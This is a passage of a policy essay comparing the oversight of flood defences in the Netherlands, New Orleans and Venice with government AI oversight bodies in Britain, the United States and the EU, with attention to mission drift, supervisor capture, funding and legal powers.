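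Fresh water has done less well. In October 2026 the cabinet decided to set priorities for maintaining and renewing roads, bridges and waterworks. Nieuwe Oogst's *Waterschappen bezorgd om politieke keuzes over beschikbaarheid zoet water* (2026) reports that the boards feared other water tasks would suffer. A month later, members of parliament raised concerns about a cut to the programme meant to secure enough fresh water, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Kamer bezorgd over bezuiniging op zoet water* (2026). Almost every board had spent extra money on drought that summer.

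Residents can vote on the boards' own taxes in the next national water board elections, which the Unie van Waterschappen has budgeted for in 2027. A board that won by promising lower taxes could put off replacing its pumping stations for years, since an old station that still runs adds little to the board's recorded costs. Lenders and supervisors might not stop it. Van Wijk and colleagues found that neither group sets hard limits on the boards' finances, and that outsiders see little risk because a board can always raise its taxes. The board would have less freedom to neglect its dikes, because the province and the State set the standards that dikes must meet and can annul a board's decisions.

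## The Orleans Levee Board

In New Orleans, as in the Netherlands, a local board shared responsibility for flood defences with the national government. The US Army Corps of Engineers designed and built the city's hurricane defences, and the Orleans Levee Board maintained them. When Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, the defences broke in about 50 places. *Flood damage after Katrina could have been prevented, expert says* (2015) puts the deaths from the flooding at more than 1,800. Some of the blame fell on the board, which also ran an airport and two marinas.

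### How a levee board came to own an airport

Louisiana created the Orleans Levee District in 1879, according to *Levees: Who's in Charge?* (2006), a chapter of the US Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina. The district's governing board traced its responsibilities to a state act of 1890.

To raise money for levees, the district reclaimed part of Lake Pontchartrain, north of the city, in the early twentieth century and sold the new land. Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee Board*, trace the later problems to this history. From the early 1930s, the airport stood on a peninsula of dredged material.

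After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, Congress made the Corps responsible for designing and building the hurricane defences. The board had to pay 30% of the cost and maintain the finished works. State law also required it to manage the property it still owned. The board's flood duties had shrunk while its businesses had not, although nobody had decided to put the businesses first.

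In the year to June 2005, the district collected more than $24 million in property tax and $14 million from its businesses. The businesses provided about 37% of the combined total. By one estimate, a riverboat casino that leased dock space brought in about a fifth of the district's revenue. Other tenants included a karate club and beauty schools. The Senate committee found from the board's minutes that the board and its committees spent more time discussing businesses than flood control.

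The board kept its emergency operations centre at the airport, outside the levees. Hurricane Georges flooded the airport in 1998, and the chief engineer called the location a "very bad joke". He said there was never any money to move the centre, but in 2003 the board spent $2.4 million repairing a fountain in a lakeside park. In June 2005 it had $21 million in unallocated general funds. Katrina flooded the centre two months later, and the staff couldn't survey the damage until rescuers had fetched them, mostly by boat.

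### Who looked after the walls

The Corps was supposed to hand over its hurricane project only when it was complete. Congress had expected the Corps to finish by 1978, at a cost of $85 million, but by 2005 the project had cost more than $750 million and was still unfinished. So the Corps sent letters handing over individual pieces. The board never acknowledged the letters, and when the Senate committee asked for them, the Corps could produce only some. The rules also required the Corps to supply an operations manual and collect a report from the board twice a year, but it supplied one page of guidelines and dropped the reports.

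By an unwritten understanding, the board dealt with "minor" problems and the Corps with "major" ones. The board had three engineers of its own.

Once a year, around the start of hurricane season, the Corps, the board and state officials inspected the defences together. They covered at least 100 miles of levees and floodwalls in about four hours. James Huey, a former president of the board, described pastries, news cameras and "a nice lunch somewhere". The inspectors checked whether the board was maintaining the defences, but they did not test the strength of the walls or measure their height.

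The May 2005 inspection did not cover the floodwalls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals because cars could not reach them. The Senate committee thought the Corps had probably never inspected these walls after building them. The board's own workers looked for animal holes and erosion while they mowed the grass, but they had no special training, and the only records of their inspections were timesheets.

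The board left some known faults unrepaired. A train wrecked a floodgate in 2004, and the railway paid for the repair, but the gate was still broken in April 2005. Huey called it an "emergency" that month but did not use his emergency powers to fix it, and later could not explain why. A levee in the east of the city was also three feet too low. The board had paid for other repairs itself and then claimed the money back from the Corps, but this time it only wrote to members of Congress. The Corps' manager for completed works told the Senate that the board had done an "outstanding job".

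### Why the canal walls broke

Three canals carried rainwater from the city's pumps to Lake Pontchartrain. A storm surge in the lake could push water back up the canals, so the Corps considered gates at their mouths or higher walls along their sides. It apparently thought the two options were equally effective. It recommended walls for the 17th Street canal, where the costs were similar, and gates for the other two, where walls would cost three to five times as much.

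The board wanted walls on all three canals instead of the gates the Corps had proposed. With the gates shut, the pumps could not have emptied rainwater into the lake during a storm, and the gates had failed in a model test. The board hired a lobbyist, and Congress ordered the walls, with the federal government paying 70% of the cost.

The Corps had meanwhile been looking for cheaper ways to build walls. The walls stood on steel sheets driven into the ground, and in the mid-1980s the Corps tested how deep the sheets had to go. Under load, the test wall leaned and a gap opened between the steel and the soil. Rogers and colleagues report that a tarpaulin covered the gap, so the engineers apparently missed it. They concluded that 17 feet was deep enough, but the sheets needed to reach 31 to 46 feet. Nobody outside the Corps reviewed the test, because the Corps' research station had dismissed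 its standing panel of outside soil experts in 1978 to save money.

During Katrina, the same kind of gap opened along the canals, and water filled it and pressed against the full depth of the steel. The 17th Street wall failed with the water about five feet below its top, and the London Avenue walls broke in two places with the water more than four feet below the design level. The three breaches caused at least $27 billion in property damage, while the shorter sheets had saved about $100 million. Even without counting the deaths, that saving was worthwhile only if the shorter sheets raised the chance of such a disaster over the life of the walls by less than about 0.4 percentage points.

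On the third canal, the agencies had not yet agreed how to finish the wall beside an old pumping station. Water poured through the gap they had left, which relieved the pressure and helped keep the other walls standing.

### Did the board's neglect cause the flood?

The Corps, the state transport department and the National Science Foundation each backed an investigation. The Corps' team concluded that a series of decisions had increased the risk without anyone recognising it. The independent group funded by the foundation, led by engineers including Raymond Seed and David Rogers, also blamed local officials. It called gates the better solution and wrote in 2006 that "dysfunctional interaction" between the levee board and the city's water board had prevented their construction. In 2008 a federal judge held the Corps responsible for the collapse of the canal walls, but a 1928 law protected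 it from paying damages.

Rogers and Seed later changed their minds about the board. With two co-authors, they read minutes of the board's engineering committee that had not been available in 2006. They found no sign that the Corps had told the board that walls would be riskier than gates, and no evidence that poor maintenance had contributed to the canal breaches. The paper's corresponding author used an address at Levees.org, a New Orleans advocacy group on one side of the dispute. But Rogers and Seed were correcting their own published finding, and the Corps' own team had reported that the 17th Street wall failed before the water reached the design level.

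The accounts and minutes are good evidence that the board had drifted from its purpose, but weak evidence that this drift caused the main breaches. A more conscientious board would still have mown the grass above steel sheets that were too short. It would have had little reason to doubt the Corps, which had built thousands of miles of river levees. Similarly, an AI regulator that checks only whether a developer follows its own safety procedures could miss a serious fault if the developer based those procedures on a misread experiment.

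The levee board may have missed a warning. Residents near the 17th Street canal reportedly found water in their yards months before the storm, and the wall later broke within several hundred feet of that spot. The water board blamed a leaking supply pipe, and the Senate committee could not determine where the water came from. Neither the levee board nor the Corps had encouraged residents to report leaks to them. If the water came from the canal, the levee board might have found the weakness in time by collecting such reports.

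Neglect more plausibly did harm away from the canals, through the broken gate, the low levee and the flooded emergency centre. The confusion over duties also slowed the response. The Corps assumed the board would deal with any breach first, but the board considered a breach a "major" problem and so the Corps' job. The Corps did not take charge of closing the canal breaches until 1 September, three days after the storm.

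The Corps had drifted too, in that it failed to update the project's design. In 1970, 1977 and 1979, government meteorologists revised the model storm on which the design was based, but the Senate committee found no evidence that the Corps changed the design in response. By 2004 the National Weather Service had warned that even some weaker hurricanes would send water over parts of the system. The outdated model storm can't explain why walls failed when the water was below their design level, but it may have contributed to the flooding where water came over the top.

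Rogers thinks an external review of the Corps' designs could have prevented the flooding. Such a review would have been a better safeguard than closer inspection of the board, but the reviewers would still have had to work out what the tarpaulin was hiding.

### The reform of 2006

After the flood, Louisiana voters approved a constitutional amendment to merge the area's levee boards into two authorities, one on each side of the Mississippi. The eastern one, the Southeast Louisiana Flood Protection Authority-East, took in the Orleans, East Jefferson and Lake Borgne Basin districts, according to the western authority's *SLFPA-W History and Legislation*.

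The reform also changed who could sit on a board. Previously, legislators nominated members and the governor appointed them. WWNO's *20 years after Katrina, politics creeping back into flood protection, raising concerns* (2025) explains that a committee of experts now proposes candidates, the governor chooses among them, and the state Senate confirms the choice. The law requires professional expertise in fields such as hydrology and civil engineering.

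AviationPros' *With Demise of Orleans Levee Board, Owner of Lakefront Airport Unclear* (2007) reported that the airport, marinas and lakefront property had passed temporarily to the governor's control. In 2010 the state created a separate body to run them. Louisiana Division of Administration's *Lakefront Management Authority General Information* records 45 meetings in one year, which suggests how much attention these assets can take.

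The reform kept the division of duties. The Corps built a new system for about $15 billion, and the two authorities operate and maintain it. In *Past-Levee Authority Commissioner Stephen Estopinal on Recent Resignations*, Estopinal, a former president of the eastern authority, points out that even a board full of experts can't tell the Corps what to do.

### The lawsuit against the oil companies

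In July 2013 the eastern authority sued 97 oil and gas companies. It argued that the canals they had dug through the coastal marshes let in salt water and destroyed land that had weakened storm surges before they reached the levees. It wanted the companies to repair the damage or pay for it. Medieval Flemish boards faced a similar threat from peat digging but treated it as a private matter.

Governor Bobby Jindal demanded that the authority drop the case. He did not reappoint John Barry, a board member and historian of the Mississippi who had led the campaign for the suit. In 2014 the legislature passed a law meant to stop the suit. A federal judge dismissed it in 2015, and an appeals court agreed in 2017 that the companies owed the authority no duty under the laws it had cited.

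The courts ended the case, not the governor. But Barry's removal showed that although the reform had made it harder to appoint unqualified members, it had not made it harder to remove qualified ones who caused trouble.

### A governor's board again

In May 2024 Governor Jeff Landry refused to advance a civil engineer whom the nominating committee had unanimously chosen, according to the timeline *Levee authority in turmoil*. A law he signed that June let him pick the board's president. He chose Roy Carubba, an engineer recommended by Shane Guidry, a friend and adviser of the governor. Carubba said he reported to Guidry, who held no public office.

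Carubba and Guidry wanted to expand the authority's police force. The regional director, who would have led the agency in a storm, clashed with them over the expansion and resigned. Four board members resigned in March 2025, leaving five of the nine seats filled. When Carubba then missed a meeting, the board lacked a quorum and could not approve its emergency plan before hurricane season began on 1 June. It approved the plan later that month. By September more than 25 staff had left, including four of the five people WWNO describes as essential in a storm.

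Carubba said Governor Landry had sent him to prevent flooding, restore the police department and stop self-dealing. He had some grounds for complaint. In a 2022 survey by the state auditor, about 30% of the staff who responded said they had experienced or witnessed discrimination in the past year. But he had not produced evidence for his more serious charges by the time Landry replaced him as president in July 2025. The new president, Peter Vicari, was a businessman who had attended one meeting. Landry had appointed him to the board instead of the head of a university's civil engineering department.

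In 2025, Landry backed a bill that would have abolished the nominating committee, but lawmakers rewrote it to keep the committee and most of the other safeguards.

The police budget rose by $3.7 million, or nearly 50%, in 2025, and the board approved another large increase in March 2026. *New Orleans levee police to see another spending boost in new budget* (Lubben, 2026) reports that the authority had added 19 police posts while a third of its engineering posts were vacant. In May, Vicari admitted to state senators that the police chief, Joshua Rondeno, had drafted his own contract. The first version could have paid him up to $910,000 if the board dismissed him without cause, according to Lubben's *Levee police chief contract questioned* (2026). The authority dismissed him on 26 June. By August he was suing, and Southeast Louisiana Flood Protection Authority-East's *Agenda* (2026) listed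 a motion to ratify his dismissal.

The old board's businesses had crowded out flood control without anyone choosing that result. People the governor had put in charge deliberately expanded the police force, so its growth is closer to conversion than to drift. The reform had taken away the marinas and the airport, but it could not stop a new side activity from growing once the governor controlled the presidency.

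The board still has some expertise. Three of its six members were professional engineers in June 2026, according to the minutes of Southeast Louisiana Flood Protection Authority-East (2026). There is also no evidence so far that the turmoil has weakened the levees. Levees.org, which disliked Landry's changes, says in *Is New Orleans ready for hurricane season 2026?* (2026) that it was reassured by the annual inspection that the Corps and a state agency completed in May. That is some reassurance, but the board's chief engineer had also expected an outstanding review from the inspection of May 2005, three months before Hurricane Katrina.

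## Venice's water magistrate and its flood barrier

The Orleans Levee Board had too few engineers to question the Army Corps' designs. In Venice, a state office called the Magistrato alle Acque, or water magistrate, had similar trouble with the private consortium that designed and built the city's flood barrier. The consortium also gave money to officials. The office took its name from a magistracy of the Venetian Republic that had looked after the lagoon for almost three centuries.

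### Keeping the lagoon from filling up

Venice stands in a shallow lagoon, separated from the Adriatic by narrow strips of sand. For a long time, sediment from rivers was a greater danger to the city than the sea, though the Republic worried about the sea too. The sediment would eventually have filled the lagoon, and Venice would have lost its port and its natural moat. Luzzini explains in *Water Management in Early Modern Venice* that most of the response was constant, small-scale work, such as dredging and repairing channels, banks and dams.

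At first several offices shared this work. From 1282, judges known as the Piovego decided which waters and marshes were public, and private claimants had to prove at least a century of possession. The judges later also licensed building. The Republic appointed temporary commissions for other problems, and by the late fifteenth century these followed one another almost without a break.

*Archivio di Stato di Venezia*, a guide to the state archives by Tiepolo, Migliardi O'Riordan and colleagues, dates the permanent magistracy to 7 August 1501, when the Council of Ten, a powerful committee of nobles, created the *savi alle acque* ("wise men for the waters"). In 1505 the Ten added a larger college with the power to make rules, then abolished it in 1515 and restored it in 1530. Until 1582 the Ten and the Senate competed over the right to elect the members, so the magistracy took most of a century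 to settle.

The water magistrate's authority extended up the rivers that flowed into the lagoon, and it could try civil and criminal cases. Within the city it shared control of the shoreline with the Piovego and another office. Insula describes constant disputes over boundaries there, and constant work to cut weeds, clear mud and rebuild timber piling.

The magistracy's main opponents were landowners who wanted to drain the marshes for farming. In 1541 the Senate tried to set up a board for land reclamation, but the magistracy blocked it. In a document in Archivio di Stato di Venezia's *Un disegno a forma di libro*, the savi ask that no new board interfere with the lagoon. The reclamation board became permanent only in 1556. Omodeo, in *Political Epistemology of Venice's Hydrology*, credits the victory of the "water party", led by the engineer Cristoforo Sabbadino, with securing centuries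 of river diversions. The largest, between 1600 and 1604, sent the main branch of the Po south of the lagoon.

This success harmed other communities. Caorle, further up the coast, was an island until sediment from the diverted rivers joined it to the mainland. Fishing communities had to adapt to waters that kept changing, and some mainland districts flooded more often. Unlike the absentee owners in Flanders, the merchants who ruled Venice lived in the city and needed its port, so they had a strong reason to keep the savi at work but much less reason to care about Caorle.

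### An inheritance tax for the waters

In 1565 the Senate gave the magistracy the revenue from a 5% tax on inheritances and bequests, with relief for the closest relatives. Venetians called this "paying the waters". The tax applied to residents of the city, and an attempt in 1617 to extend it to the whole state lasted only two years. The mainland began to pay in 1746. The magistracy also collected smaller charges, including one from 1637 on the timber rafts that damaged the lagoon on their way to Venice.

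This levy was earmarked and fell on people whom the lagoon protected, and the magistracy did not have to request it each year. But the yield depended on who had died and what they owned, which had little to do with how much silt needed dredging.

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the Republic often appointed an inquisitor, from inside or outside the magistracy, to examine the magistracy's finances, punish abuses and pursue unpaid tax. The magistracy's registers also record auctions for work on the sandbars and rivers, so contractors had at least a formal chance to compete. These checks show that the Republic expected abuses, but they don't prove that it prevented them. The magistracy also sold minor offices.

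The water magistrate had its own expertise. Nobles served on the boards for fixed terms, while their technical advisers served for life. The college also consulted experienced fishermen about the state of the lagoon, and in 1721 the Senate created a post of public mathematician for the hydraulic engineer Bernardino Zendrini. With this advice the Republic could reject even a distinguished figure's proposal. In 1712 its official cartographer, Vincenzo Coronelli, proposed diverting floodwater from the river Adige into Lake Garda. After a long debate the authorities rejected the plan as too difficult, too expensive and likely to flood Habsburg territory downstream.

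### What ended in 1797

The magistracy ended with the Republic in 1797. Austrian and Napoleonic governments then managed the waters through a series of commissions, inspectorates and public works departments. Another office collected the inheritance tax until 1806.

In 1907, four decades after Venice joined Italy, the state created a new office under the old name. It was a branch of the national public works administration, responsible for the Veneto and the province of Mantua. It had no inheritance tax and no criminal court, and its president answered to the government in Rome.

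Venice's first water magistracy lasted 296 years. The second was created 110 years after the first ended and lasted 107 years, until the government abolished it in 2014. Luzzini writes that the old magistracy outlived the Republic and continued intermittently until 2014, and *MOSE*, a post on the blog I Am Not Making This Up, laments the loss of an agency with 500 years of history. The modern office inherited little of the system that had funded and checked the old one, so its failure is weak evidence about how such a system fares over time.

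### One supplier for everything

On 4 November 1966 the sea rose 194 cm above Venice's reference level and flooded almost the whole city. A 1984 law allowed the state to entrust the study, design and construction of new defences to a single concessionaire, by private negotiation and without a tender. The concession went to the Consorzio Venezia Nuova, a group of Italian construction companies formed in 1982. The water magistrate supervised the consortium's work.

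The consortium's main project was MOSE, a barrier of 78 hollow steel gates across the lagoon's three inlets. The gates normally lie full of water on the seabed. When a high tide is due, operators pump in compressed air, which drives out the water and lifts the gates until they close off the sea.

Because one supplier had the whole job, the magistrate had no rival bids to compare its prices with. An opinion piece in Blitz Quotidiano reports that the Mantovani group, a member of the consortium, received the €250 million contract for the hinges without a tender. The consortium also earned a 12% fee on the cost of the works, so it had little reason to recommend a cheap solution.

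Suppose, with invented costs, that two designs protect the city equally well, but one costs €1 billion and the other €3 billion. The company that writes the study comparing them would earn a fee of €120 million on the first or €360 million on the second. A supervisor could spend €20 million on its own study and still save money on average if this raised the chance of choosing the cheaper design by more than one percentage point.

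It is less clear whether Venice had such a choice. Studies that the city council began in the early 2000s found that other works could lower high water by up to 20 cm, according to Campaign for Living Venice's *MOSE Becomes State Property* (2026). With those works, the barrier would not have had to close for moderate tides, but they would not have stopped a flood like the one in 1966.

The magistrate's dependence on the consortium probably grew as the project went on. Each study and test taught the consortium's engineers more about the lagoon and the gates. To challenge them, the magistrate needed its own engineers and models, or reviewers the consortium did not pay. Rejecting the consortium's work also became harder, because no other company was ready to take over. Even an honest president who suspected a fault would have had to choose between accepting the consortium's assurances and halting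 work on the city's flood defence.

An AI oversight body could get into this position without any bribery. A developer might supply the only tools for examining its models, train the body's staff to use them and explain what the results mean.

### The arrests and what the courts established

On 4 June 2014 police arrested 35 people, including the mayor of Venice, over bribes and illegal political funding connected with MOSE. Prosecutors alleged that companies in the consortium had built up secret funds by inflating invoices, and that the consortium had paid two former presidents of the water magistrate €400,000 a year.

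One of the two, Patrizio Cuccioletta, who led the magistrate from 2008 to 2011, accepted a plea bargain of two years' imprisonment and the confiscation of €750,000. The other stood trial and was not convicted. Giancarlo Galan, a former president of the Veneto region, also accepted a plea bargain, with a sentence of two years and ten months and the confiscation of €2.6 million. In Italy, a plea bargain leads to a sentence without a full trial and is not formally a confession.

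In 2017 a Venice court sentenced the former infrastructure minister Altero Matteoli to four years for corruption. He denied the charge and died that December, before an appeal court could hear his case, so the conviction never became final. The court did not convict the mayor. Giovanni Mazzacurati, who had run the consortium for decades and whose statements were central to the investigation, died in 2019 without standing trial.

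These outcomes are strong evidence that Cuccioletta took money from the consortium he supervised as head of the magistrate. They don't show which of his approvals an honest president would have refused, or that the bribes explain the choice of design. The consortium received its sole concession more than twenty years before he took office, and that concession would have weakened supervision even without the bribes.

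About ten days after the arrests, the cabinet decided to abolish the magistrate. Its duties passed to the Provveditorato, the state's public works office for north-eastern Italy. The consortium, which the magistrate had supervised, survived. State-appointed administrators took it over at the end of 2014, and a liquidator has run it since 2020. The state still relied on it in May 2026, when Consorzio Venezia Nuova's *Incarico per esecuzione e gestione delle attività di manutenzione* (2026) announced a direct award, without a competitive tender, for maintenance at all three inlets.

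### A late barrier that works

Construction began in 2003, and the builders expected to finish in 2011. The barrier first protected the city on 3 October 2020, by which time its cost had grown to about €5.5 billion. Some of the delay came after the arrests, while the administrators were sorting out the consortium's contracts and finances, so corruption can't account for all of it.

The delay was itself expensive, because the gates were in place but not yet in service when the tide reached 187 cm in November 2019. In a motion, the regional party Lega Veneto (2026) describes this as the second-worst high water in the city's recent history.

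Since then the barrier has mostly worked as its designers promised. In November 2022 it kept Venice dry while the sea outside rose above 170 cm. Its best-known failure came in December 2020, when forecasters underestimated the tide. They predicted a level below the one at which operators then raised the gates, so the gates stayed down and St Mark's Square flooded.

Operators had raised the barrier 156 times by August 2026, according to Zazoom's *Venezia al Mose servono ritocchi per 16 milioni* (2026). That is about 27 times a year, but L'Indipendente's *Studio internazionale il Mose non basterà a salvare Venezia* (2026) reports 24 closures in roughly the first 50 days of 2026. It also describes a study that found the barrier will not be enough to save the city in the long run as the sea continues to rise.

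Frequent closures also harm the lagoon. The Republic spent centuries keeping sediment out of it, but its successors now have to worry about the salt marshes getting too little. University of Padua researchers found that the barrier reduces the sediment reaching the marshes by 32%, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Il Mose salva Venezia ma distrugge la laguna* (2026).

### Who pays for the gates now

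The state has since created another supervisor, the Autorità per la Laguna di Venezia, whose full name includes "Nuovo Magistrato alle Acque". Distretto Veneziano Ricerca's *Febbraio 2026* (2026) reports that a decree established it in 2020, but it did not take charge of MOSE until January 2025 or become fully operational until 13 February 2026. It both runs the barrier and safeguards the lagoon, so it will have to weigh the harm to the marshes against its own operation of the gates.

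The national government pays for upkeep, but the money has been unreliable. The authority's programme for 2025 still included €39 million for maintenance left over from 2024, according to Adriaports. That December, more than €41 million had not reached the consortium, according to L'Indipendente's *Mose, il pozzo senza fondo di soldi pubblici* (2025). The national budget then provided €69 million a year until 2028, but Campaign for Living Venice's *Funds Blocked in Rome* (2026) described the barrier as again at risk of a halt in June 2026.

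The government released money later that month, but sent it to the Provveditorato instead of the new authority. Trade unions and the opposition Democratic Party protested that this effectively put the authority under outside control, according to Zazoom's *Arrivano i soldi per Mose e lavoratori ma sindacati e Pd protestano* (2026).

The authority also needs people who know how to maintain the gates. It has set up a management company, which is to take on an experienced firm or research centre as a partner. Campaign for Living Venice's *New Management Company Created for MOSE* (2026) reports that the partner will help manage about €40 million of maintenance a year until 2034. Choosing the partner through open competition would be an improvement on 1984. But after eight years of repairs, the partner may know the gates far better than the authority unless the authority trains its own engineers.

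By November 2026, operating and maintaining the barrier was estimated to cost €120 million a year, against an allocation of €63 million, according to Zazoom's *Mose di Venezia mancano oltre 400 milioni € per gestione e manutenzione* (2026). The shortfall up to 2034 is more than €400 million. Little of the annual cost depends on how often the gates rise. L'Indipendente puts each closure at €200,000–300,000, so an average year of 27 closures costs about €5–8 million. Most of the other spending can be postponed without leaving the city unprotected at the next high tide, and 72 of the 78 gates are still waiting for reconditioning.

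## Government bodies that oversee AI

Italy's cabinet decided to abolish Venice's water magistrate about ten days after the arrests. Governments could close some of the bodies that oversee AI just as quickly, because no law requires them to exist.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models but cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine developers. New York State is setting up an office to collect developers' safety reports, and large developers will pay for the office.

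| Body | Legal basis | Source of money | Access to models | Power to compel or fine | Who could redirect or close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government decision | National budget | Voluntary | None | The prime minister |
| US CAISI | Government decision | Yearly appropriation | Voluntary | None | The commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers set by EU law | EU budget | Compulsory on request | Both | The Commission, but only new EU law can remove the powers |
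| New York office | State law | Charges on large developers | Reports only | Both, with modest fines | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding the state law |

### Britain's institute

The British government founded the institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In an annual report published in July 2026, DSIT (2026) wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, had over 100 technical staff and had access agreements with the major developers. Eight days later, the prime minister broke up the department. The institute's access agreements are voluntary, and the Financial Times has reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

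*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but lists ten gaps in the British system. The institute has no legal right to see a model before release. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a release. The committee also wants independent checks on developers' safety claims and better protection for whistleblowers.

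When the prime minister broke up DSIT on 22 July, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) covers the move in half a sentence. Four months after the move, the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed the institute as part of DSIT.

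The move brought the institute closer to power. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that letter to brief the prime minister on the growing risks, and he asked them to publish it. But the Cabinet Office now also leads the effort to get civil servants to use AI, and a new taskforce beside it is meant to help AI contribute to growth. The ministers who hear the institute's warnings therefore have other goals, which acting on those warnings could hinder. Venice's new lagoon authority has a similar conflict.

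Parliament's supervision of the institute is also weak. In July the Business and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, asked to meet the institute's staff. On 7 September it complained to the director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The institute was changing departments at the time, which may explain the delay. The same committee, under a longer name, wrote the November report on the ten gaps. But its formal remit is the business department, which absorbed the institute's former department, and the institute is now elsewhere.

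In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), compared the government's task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Narayan said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first inspectorate had four inspectors for thousands of mills, but the act of 1833 let them enter a mill while it was running. The AI institute has over 100 experts but no right of entry. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". At the end of November, however, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government was still offering companies the institute's evaluations rather than requiring them.

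The institute's money comes from general government spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October but did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over four years, the increase would be worth £30 million a year. A later chancellor could decline to renew it without closing the institute.

The same package funds a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to supervise these companies, so the conflict of interest is limited. But the credits could hide the full cost of running the lab, just as State subsidies hid the full cost of running Dutch pumping stations.

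### The new names of 2025

Both national institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. The British one dropped the word first, in February. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had emphasised understanding the risks of advanced AI and making it possible to govern it. It also argued that governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations, because developers' own safety research had no common standard.

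DSIT called the institute's name change from "Safety" to "Security" a "reset". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. It linked the new name to the government's refusal that week to sign a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. On this reading, Britain was following the United States in putting growth ahead of regulation.

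The government presented the change as a clearer focus on the most serious risks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. That concern is broader than crime, and the institute's later work suggests that it survived the renaming. In November 2026, 21 months after the renaming, the prime minister warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, drawing on talks with the institute and the heads of AI companies.

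In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the center to help American companies innovate and to oppose burdensome foreign rules. He also told it to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and to keep evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

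There is a stronger case than in Britain for calling this a retreat from safety, because Lutnick gave the center a commercial purpose that could conflict with its testing. For example, an unfavourable report on an American model might help a foreign competitor. The change can also be seen as a clearer focus, since a small staff can test for cyber and weapons risks more rigorously than for every social harm. The center could also keep doing useful tests under a name that its political superiors liked.

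Both governments announced these changes, so neither was drift. A later minister could use the same kind of announcement to make either institute test only foreign models or stop publishing its results. An institute that worries about this may avoid findings that would annoy the minister, even if the minister never interferes.

### A ceiling on the American budget

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that Congress attached to NIST's money for fiscal year 2026. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand its AI work through CAISI. The $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have given the center less without disobeying Congress.

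Even the full $10 million is less than half of what the Orleans Levee District collected in property tax in the year before Hurricane Katrina. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including computing power and overheads, a figure invented for illustration, the money would pay for 25 people, about a quarter of the British institute's technical staff. This may understate what the center can do, since it may also draw on other NIST staff and funds.

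Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop (2026). At a hearing in January 2026, he asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whether the center had enough. Kratsios replied that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In an April letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of the House asked the appropriations committee to fully fund NIST's AI work in the next fiscal year.

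The White House and Congress both support the center, so it may well get more money. But yearly appropriations make it hard to plan. Congress gave NIST as a whole $392 million more for 2026 than for the year before, and $492 million more than President Trump proposed. It settled these figures in January, more than three months after the fiscal year began. If the center wants to hire someone from a frontier developer, it can't promise that the job will still have funding in two years.

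Several bills would establish the center in law. One is a bipartisan discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would authorise funding for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, which it has mostly not done for levee safety.

A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035 (Congress.wiki, 2026). It would also require reports and audits from an inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. England's drainage boards show why such outside checks matter. The bill would make the center more permanent but not much more powerful, because most of its work would remain voluntary.

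A statute also preserves whatever purpose its drafters choose. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), another draft, would establish a center to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. A later commerce secretary who wanted the center to put safety first would have to work within that aim or persuade Congress to change it. The present arrangement is insecure, but it would let a sympathetic secretary restore the old mandate in a day.

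### Europe's power to fine

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to DLA Piper (2025). The powers the Office uses come from the EU's AI Act, which is harder to change than a Commission decision. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones.

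Whether these large fines deter a developer depends on its chance of getting caught and the fine it expects. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €200 million by skipping a risk assessment. The maximum fine is €600 million, so skipping the assessment saves money on average if the chance of that fine is below one in three. If the developer expects a fine of only €150 million, skipping it saves money even if the Office always finds out.

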